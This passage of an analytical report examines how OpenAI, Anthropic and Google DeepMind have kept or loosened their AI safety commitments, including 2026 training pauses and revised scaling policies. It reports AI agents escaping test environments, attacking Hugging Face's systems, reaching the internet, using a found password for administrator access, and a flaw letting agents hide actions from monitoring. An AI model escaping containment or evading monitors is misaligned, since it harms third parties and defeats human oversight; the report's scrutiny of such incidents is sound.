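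Investors gained too, because their shares became ordinary equity, without the cap on returns that OpenAI had presented in 2023 as a protection against recklessness. The change increased the prize for winning that the last chapter described. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* put the company's value at over $500 billion and reported OpenAI's estimate that its foundation's endowment was worth about $130 billion. It also noted that the new structure cleared the way for a public share offering, which would increase the pressure to make money for shareholders.

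OpenAI's description of its purpose changed over the same period. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording from year to year and finds that in 2024 the company cut several sentences down to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and dropped the word "safely." *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the deletion with the restructuring, though OpenAI shortened the statement the year before it completed the restructuring. Nobody could have enforced the word "safely," and the state officials' 2025 terms bind OpenAI much more tightly than any mission statement did.

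### A safety framework with a way out

Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI committed to putting safeguards around a model with a High capability before releasing it, and around one with a Critical capability while still developing it. It also committed to halting development of a model with a Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. The commitment to halt applies only when a dangerous capability appears, regardless of what rivals do.

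Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

If Birch releases a model without safeguards that can help someone design a weapon, people who want that help will go to Birch, and Alder's strict safeguards will protect very few people. The clause is defensible for this kind of misuse. It makes much less sense for accidents, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own chance of escaping control even if the first has already escaped. Also, if several companies adopt the same clause, one careless release permits all of them to relax their safeguards a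 little, and each relaxation can become a reason for the next.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. Its own rule requires it to announce any use, so this is one of the easier promises for outsiders to monitor, as long as the company follows that rule.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. By the end of September, three further acts of restraint had followed.

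| Trigger | What OpenAI held back | Duration | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models nearing release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Continuing safety work | Its share offering | Until at least 2027 | Anthropic listed first, in November |
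| An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Permanent, for that model | GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

The August pause came while OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in the model, and it stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with the most dangerous cyber functions restricted. OpenAI can say it followed its framework, since it specified safeguards before going ahead, but it also wrote the standard for those safeguards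 and decided when it had met them.

The September pause was broader, covering internal use of the models as well as training, so it deprived OpenAI's researchers of their best tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company spent the pause having teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, which OpenAI then closed.

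The eleven-day pause lasted about a seventh of the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has spoken of a competitive disadvantage, but no outsider has measured it. The restriction that OpenAI kept after the pause may put it at a greater disadvantage. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company intends to train its frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards against unapproved actions online. Models that will later work on the internet therefore have to learn without it, and OpenAI has set no date for lifting the restriction.

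Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, caused only a short delay for OpenAI's customers. They would have had that model at some point in October, and they had a better one by the middle of November, between two and a half and seven weeks later.

It is hardest to judge how much OpenAI gave up by postponing its share offering. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that OpenAI was holding off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts. OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money ahead of Anthropic. But with a security crisis under way and investigators asking questions, it might have had trouble selling shares at a good price anyway. Waiting also spared it the shareholder pressure of a listing at a time when it wanted to be free to stop work.

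### What OpenAI did next

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that OpenAI released both models on 17 November. Astra is for demanding professional work, while Sol is a cheaper model for everyday use. By OpenAI's figures, Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted both models as "a new standard for professional work".

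Both models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. Under the 2025 framework, a model gets that rating if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, as its framework requires, but neither limits how fast the company can use such a model to build the next one.

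Later in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over the years, asked rivals to do the same, and suggested using the measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means that training is working. If every company published its figures promptly, each could see whether the others were speeding up in secret, the problem that shortened truces in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The companies would still have to agree on how to respond if one was.

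OpenAI also let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carry out a pilot review inside the company, though what they could establish was limited. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

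At about the time training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of the *Wall Street Journal*'s account. The three said nobody had told them in writing what they had mishandled. They also said they had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

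OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to punish leaks, but the firings may make employees hesitate to tell anyone when they see OpenAI break a safety promise, even if the company didn't intend that.

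California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day before the new models came out. In 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had predicted that under the new structure "safety will be prioritized". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the July attack to a culture that puts growth first. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and obstructed the state's investigation. It states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

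No court has yet tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman said the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Rivals have disclosed similar incidents, so this is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it does not address the charge that the company misled the public about its precautions.

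### Did Altman change his mind?

Altman's stated views on the danger have moved in both directions. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he asked the Senate to license the most powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In April 2026, in *Our principles*, he recalled OpenAI's nervousness in 2019 about releasing an early model, GPT-2, and called it a "misplaced worry". By September, after the events of July, he was agreeing with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down.

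One reading is that Altman follows the evidence. For years the feared disasters didn't happen, and he relaxed. When his own company's agents attacked another firm, he raised his estimate of the danger and acted on it. In its April principles, OpenAI foresaw pauses in which it would work with others, but in September it stopped alone. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also fits this reading, because it was prompted by an internal test result rather than damage to an outsider. A company that cared only about appearances could have released the model and hoped that nothing went wrong.

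The less charitable reading is that OpenAI shows restraint only after it fails in public. Its long pauses followed incidents that it had to explain to victims, journalists and officials. Even its decision to cancel the release came a week after the September breach, when another accident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI was worse at keeping promises that required sacrifices in quiet times. It reportedly didn't deliver the computing power for superalignment, stopped mentioning the Charter clause, and dropped the profit cap when investors wanted it removed.

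The second reading accounts for more of the record before 2026. The two readings are harder to tell apart after July, because a leader who had changed his mind and one who was managing a scandal would both have paused, though they would behave differently once the attention faded. The ban on internet access during training is mild evidence of a real change, since OpenAI kept it after the pause ended even though it makes the company's daily work harder. The November release is evidence against a real change. OpenAI released its first model with a High self-improvement rating less than seven weeks after restarting training, in the same month that Altman and Brockman were warning about superintelligence outrunning human control.

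This discussion may depend too much on Altman's private beliefs. How well OpenAI has kept its promises matters more to rivals and governments deciding what to expect from it.

### What others can rely on

OpenAI's most specific promises describe actions it would take, but they usually leave the conditions for taking them vague, as in the Charter clause. The framework defines levels of danger in some detail but lets OpenAI decide which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's most precise pledge was on computing power. It gave a percentage and a number of years, and according to *Fortune*, OpenAI broke it within the first year.

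During the pauses of 2026, OpenAI idled its best models, delayed a product and let its main rival reach the stock market first. Its willingness to accept these losses counts in its favour, but they were all temporary, and the company was back at full commercial speed by the middle of November. The record doesn't show how it would behave if safety required giving up a year's growth, or a lead it couldn't recover.

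No rival has clearly pulled ahead of OpenAI during a pause. When OpenAI stopped work in September, it was in a strong position, having released its most capable model less than three weeks earlier. The Charter clause was written for a case in which somebody else is about to win, so that promise remains untested. The clause on rivals' releases also gives OpenAI some room to loosen its safeguards if it falls behind a careless competitor.

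Outsiders can check more than they could in 2023, but mostly what OpenAI lets them see. Management announced the pauses itself, so they don't show whether the foundation's safety committee would stop a release over Altman's objection. The attorneys general have the clearest power to compel him, and they have already used it once, to keep the nonprofit in control. California based its new case on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on the 2025 agreement. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices named in the complaint. If the state wins, OpenAI's rivals will have a better reason to believe the company's public statements about its precautions, because misleading statements will have cost it money.

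## Anthropic and Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021 with six former colleagues. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* traces the company to a belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies help build it. The founders concluded that a safety-minded company should work at the frontier, where it could study the most capable systems and influence how its rivals built theirs.

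Amodei has strong reasons both to hurry and to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, each year of delay means a great many preventable deaths. But he also sees a serious risk of disaster. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, recalled him repeatedly putting the risk at 15–25%.

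### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a safety practice and still does well commercially, its rivals will come under pressure to adopt it too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, and when they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

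The history of safety frameworks gives this theory some support. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because METR was already promoting the idea and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. Loopholes may spread the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a careless rival had already made the world more dangerous, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later.

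Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Amodei's second essay, worries that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring much about it, which would mislead the other companies. That seems a minor problem if the practice is good. Which practices can spread this way matters more. A company can publish a policy or invite outside evaluators without losing its place in the race, so it may well do so to attract a few good engineers. It is much less likely to give up six months of progress for them, and people who have just taken a job at a frontier company probably won't ask it to.

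The main objection to the strategy is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Adding a third team to the earlier example of two teams with an enmity of 1 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. To bring the risk back down, the newcomer would have to reduce everyone's enmity by a third. The formula assumes that all the teams are alike, which Anthropic's founders would dispute, but it implies that a safety-minded entrant initially raises the risk and has to offset that increase.

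Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz responds by asking, in effect, why Anthropic needs to lead if it could have much of the same influence from second place. Anthropic's best answer is probably that the leader gets the best recruits and can study the most dangerous systems first, though every other company wants to lead for the same reasons.

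Another objection is that Anthropic makes the AI race seem acceptable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark sincerely believed their warnings, but quoted the commentator Liron Shapira's complaint that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

How much Anthropic has sped up the AI race depends on what would have happened without it. In its first few years it probably made little difference, because OpenAI and Google were already competing and it was ChatGPT that alarmed Google in late 2022. That is harder to argue now. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*,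 an Associated Press report. A company improving its models that quickly forces its rivals to respond, whatever example it sets on safety.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had promised to keep up with the frontier without moving it forward. The dispute over whether it had made this promise became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests.

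Two people have described what Amodei told them in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood that the company wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen wrote on LessWrong that he discussed the matter with Amodei in October 2022 and came away with the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to raise the standard before it caught up.

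The written evidence is mixed. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and started to deploy it once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. This closely matches Branwen's account. But a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023 described plans for a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead to catch. Nobody has published a document in which Anthropic promises never to release the most capable model.

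Most likely, Amodei described what he intended at the time, and his listeners took it for a commitment. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that Anthropic hadn't caused the previous winter's acceleration, but that once it had happened, the company did what it needed to do to stay at the frontier. If the understanding allowed for this, Anthropic may not have broken it. But the understanding isn't much use as a promise if the only people who can say what it meant remember it differently.

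### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its main written promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. The policy, modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, sorted Anthropic's models into AI Safety Levels. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg profile, explains the two levels that mattered most at first. A model at level 2 might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below, and Anthropic promised to stop if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

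| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exception for what others do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety procedures | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, and then only after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It would pause training a model that needed stronger security until the security was in place | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
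| 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay development if the danger was serious and it had a significant lead | Without such a lead, it no longer promises to delay |

Amodei kept to the policy at least once when it was inconvenient. In February 2025, safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After nearly a week, the team decided the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae, though the delay was very short.

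In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached level 3, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. There may be good technical reasons to treat insiders separately, since they are extremely hard to stop, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

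Version 3.0 went much further, and Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic gave three main reasons when it published the policy. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the old rules were hard to apply. Governments hadn't introduced the regulation it had expected. And it thought no company could meet the security requirements at the highest levels on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

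RogerDearnaley, the commenter who recalled Amodei's estimates, used numbers to illustrate the argument for this. Suppose Amodei thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe. But Altman or Musk could make the same argument about their own companies. Distrusting a rival has much the same effect as enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

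Critics also point out that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is hard, and that Anthropic gave such circumstances as its reasons for dropping the old promise. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change was more evidence that society wasn't prepared for the dangers, and he worried that without clear thresholds the risk could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. The new condition is also hard to meet, because the American companies are so close together that Anthropic may rarely have a lead it considers significant.

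The new policy has some advantages. It commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Mowshowitz, a critic of the company's strategy, says that such reports from Anthropic and its rivals often contain embarrassing or very alarming information. A strict rule about pausing can also make a company less honest, because the people who measure the danger know that finding too much of it will stop the business. The new policy reduces that incentive to understate the risk, although it also leaves Anthropic less obliged to act on what it finds.

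Amodei still makes one unconditional promise. In his November essay he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz asks why he expects the company to notice if AI couldn't be built safely, and the essay's account of the founders' thinking doesn't explain this.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the old promise, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for them than it had yet reached. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The delay was rather like what the old promise had required. Amodei also announced several other restrictions.

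| Measure | What Anthropic held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of the next model's pretraining, from November to January or later | Smaller-scale research and the sale of existing models |
| Release pause | The general release of new frontier models, until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse | Access to the models it had released on 9 November |
| Waiting period | For 14 days, the use of a newly trained frontier model in research to make its successors more capable | Safety and security research with the new model, and capability research with older ones |

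Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models. It was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet. These moves could be the most lasting of the measures, because an engineer who changes teams for a year does far less capability work than one whose project starts six weeks late.

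Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies. If "a few months" means three, the delay would use up nearly half of a typical lead over an American rival. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies.

The delay looks smaller next to Anthropic's own speed. If the company is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it would have at the old speed, and it didn't stop all work. Anthropic probably also lost less ground to OpenAI than Amodei's comparison suggests, because OpenAI had paused parts of its own training in August and September. Google is a bigger worry for Anthropic. It released four Gemini 4 models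 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans.

Anthropic had also released two of its own most powerful models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Pretraining was originally due to start that month. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The delay had little immediate effect on sales, because customers had new products to buy while the company held back the next one. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That is consistent with what Amodei had asked for in September. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays in launching models "costly", without giving a figure.

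Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake. A better reason to believe the delay happened is that, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus, published in late October, already disclosed a postponement of more than a month. New shareholders could sue the company for inventing a delay in a prospectus, so the claim is more believable than one that appears only in an essay.

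But the same disclosure makes the announcement a little less impressive. The prospectus reportedly described the postponement as a way to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to protect them, since a competitor that stole the weights would get the product for nothing. By the end of November, Amodei was also presenting the postponement as an example of how to control the pace of frontier AI development.

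He said that no incident had prompted the delay, but it came after a bad year for Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to get administrator access. The suspicion that OpenAI shows restraint only after embarrassing failures therefore applies to Anthropic too, though less strongly because its announcement didn't directly follow a particular breach.

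Amodei wants Congress to pass a law keeping new models out of capability research for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, less than a quarter of even the shorter period he proposes for everyone. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to design the next. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described Anthropic's rule as experimental. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic will presumably decide which models those are.

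A fourteen-day wait may not slow the company much, since its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new one's advantage over it. But that advantage grows as AI takes over more of the research. According to Freedom Bunker, METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so even a short wait is aimed at the right target, the use of AI in research.

### The trust, the bills and the shareholders

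The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, is supposed to stop commercial pressure from changing the company's purpose. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees hold a special class of shares that let them choose one director at first and more as the company grew. They serve one-year terms and pick their own successors, and Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain actions that could significantly change the business.

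The trustees have only indirect power over Amodei, through the directors they choose, and they can't block a training run or order a pause themselves. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and a crisis might unite them, much as most of OpenAI's staff united behind Altman in 2023.

Outsiders can learn little from the trust's record. Under the old scaling policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving any changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to object before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. No objection has become public. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, or they may have objected in private and lost, but in either case the trust didn't preserve the promise.

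The company's computing contracts push in the opposite direction. The payments due within a year average about $8 billion every six weeks, and Anthropic owes that money whether or not it is training a new model. It can use the computers for other work during a delay, such as serving customers, so the six-week delay wasted far less than $8 billion.

Anthropic has also grown so fast that any slowdown would look like failure. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, when the company was valued at $61 billion and still losing money. Sixteen months later, its valuation briefly reached $2 trillion. Investors who paid those prices expect the growth to continue. Freedom Bunker says that Anthropic's prospectus described a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier.

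The share offering of 19 November, at $83 a share, raised enough to pay more than a year's computing bills at the current rate, which gives Amodei more time to be cautious if he wants to be. The company also warned investors repeatedly before the listing that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, so they can't easily complain that it misled them. But employees now own shares whose price they can check every day, and the company will need that price to stay high if it wants to keep attracting staff with shares.

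Investors' first reaction was encouraging. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. This doesn't prove that investors approve of restraint, because the shares had fallen the week before and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described the rise as a rebound. Investors may also have thought six weeks was too short to matter.

Some critics suspect that the warnings help to sell the company. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the share offering. Warning that a product may soon be able to improve itself does make the product sound valuable. However, Amodei was already worried about AI safety in 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, five years before he started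 the company.

### How the promises hold up

Anthropic's original promise to pause was more specific than anything in OpenAI's Charter, because it included a condition that the company's own tests were supposed to detect. The promise lasted less than two and a half years. Amodei specified the length of the measures he announced in November, but left their conditions vague. Anthropic will start pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety, but it hasn't said exactly what would satisfy it.

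Anthropic has made some sacrifices for the sake of restraint. Amodei says that it has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead, and that it probably did so in spring 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He may be right, but this is his own estimate, and Anthropic released another model of the same class to the public about two months later. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Anthropic also risked losing government business when it refused some Pentagon demands in early 2026, but that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not the speed of development.

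Anthropic has at least been frank about whether it would keep going if a rival pulled ahead. Its current policy promises a delay only if it has a significant lead. The six-week postponement goes further than the policy requires, and is a small act of unilateral restraint. It also suggests that Amodei may be more cautious than his company's written rules require. Rivals can take some comfort from that while he is in charge, but they can't hold him to it.

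Outsiders have only weak means of enforcing Anthropic's safety commitments. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to follow a published safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a document separate from its scaling policy to comply with that law. The company could therefore break the scaling policy without necessarily breaking the law. Anthropic gives outside evaluators some access, but Mowshowitz says it is less than the company promised, and Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

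Going public has made it easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue its directors for failing to weigh the company's public purpose against profit. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and under that state's law a shareholder needed 2% of all the shares to bring such a suit before the listing, but now needs only $2 million worth. Courts give directors a great deal of latitude in these cases, so a shareholder who thought that Anthropic was moving recklessly would probably lose, but the company might have to explain its decisions to a judge.

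Anthropic faces a more immediate test in January. If the safety work isn't finished by then, Amodei will have to either extend the delay while a rival advances or decide that the work is good enough. Google says its latest Gemini model already ranks first on a leading index of coding agents, the business Anthropic depends on most.

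## Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis gave up control of his laboratory in January 2014, when he and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold DeepMind to Google. They had started it in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google could afford computers and researchers that a start-up couldn't. NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* reports a price of around $650 million. Hassabis is among the most openly cautious people in the industry, but since the sale others have had the final say over how cautious his laboratory can be.

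### The safety terms of the sale

Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026). He has said that Google accepted the conditions that it wouldn't use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work and would set up an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that Google and DeepMind had also signed an agreement giving this board legal control of DeepMind's core technology if the laboratory ever built AGI. On paper, the board's powers go further than those of Anthropic's trust.

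There is little evidence that the board did anything. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a first meeting in 2015, which Musk hosted at SpaceX. One of Musk's aides recalled that Musk left convinced Google had no intention of limiting its own power. Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Google never named the board's members, and there is no known case of them overruling the company.

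The founders also spent years trying to get DeepMind a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology, and that they had considered, among other ideas, a legal form normally used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told his staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work instead.

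Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders could have refused to sell, but after the sale they could only threaten to resign. Any safeguard they wanted had to be in the original contract, in a form an outsider could enforce, but the agreement Hodson described was secret.

### What ChatGPT changed

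Google showed some restraint before 2023. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general release, partly to protect its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened a rival chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its American AI laboratory, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined unit. The company said in Pichai and Hassabis's announcement, *Google DeepMind*, that the merger would speed up its progress and help it develop more capable systems more safely. Hassabis had been running a research laboratory that could choose its own problems. Now he had to produce Gemini, the family of models that Google's products would depend on, and keep up with OpenAI.

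Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026) reported Hassabis saying that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer if the decision had been his, and blaming a frantic race between companies and countries. When shortages of memory chips were slowing the industry, he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". But in February 2025 Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who holds a large share of Alphabet's votes, told the Gemini staff that the final race to AGI was on and that sixty hours a week was the most productive amount to work.

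### A pause if everyone joins

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause to let regulators and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said, according to a newsletter by Robert Wright that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduced. He added that he had always hoped researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. He has compared this to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together.

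If Hassabis meant his answer, his estimate of the danger is above the lower of Fudenberg and Koh's two cut-offs. The answer doesn't show that his estimate is also above the upper cut-off, where he would slow down even if nobody followed.

The condition gives every company a veto, so a leader can promise almost anything on these terms with little risk of having to do it. Suppose eight companies must agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all eight agree is about 17%. If Hassabis had required only the three leading American companies, it would be about 51%. In reality the companies' decisions would influence one another, and some of the companies are Chinese, so Beijing would probably have to consent as well.

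Hassabis was also speaking only for himself. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind, but he reported to Sundar Pichai, who didn't make the same offer.

A public answer of this kind can still help, because rivals who believe Hassabis have a little less reason to doubt Google. In *Racing to Ruin*, mutual doubt kept companies racing even when they were willing to hold back. Rivals would have more reason to believe Hassabis if he named a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

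### The plan for a standards body

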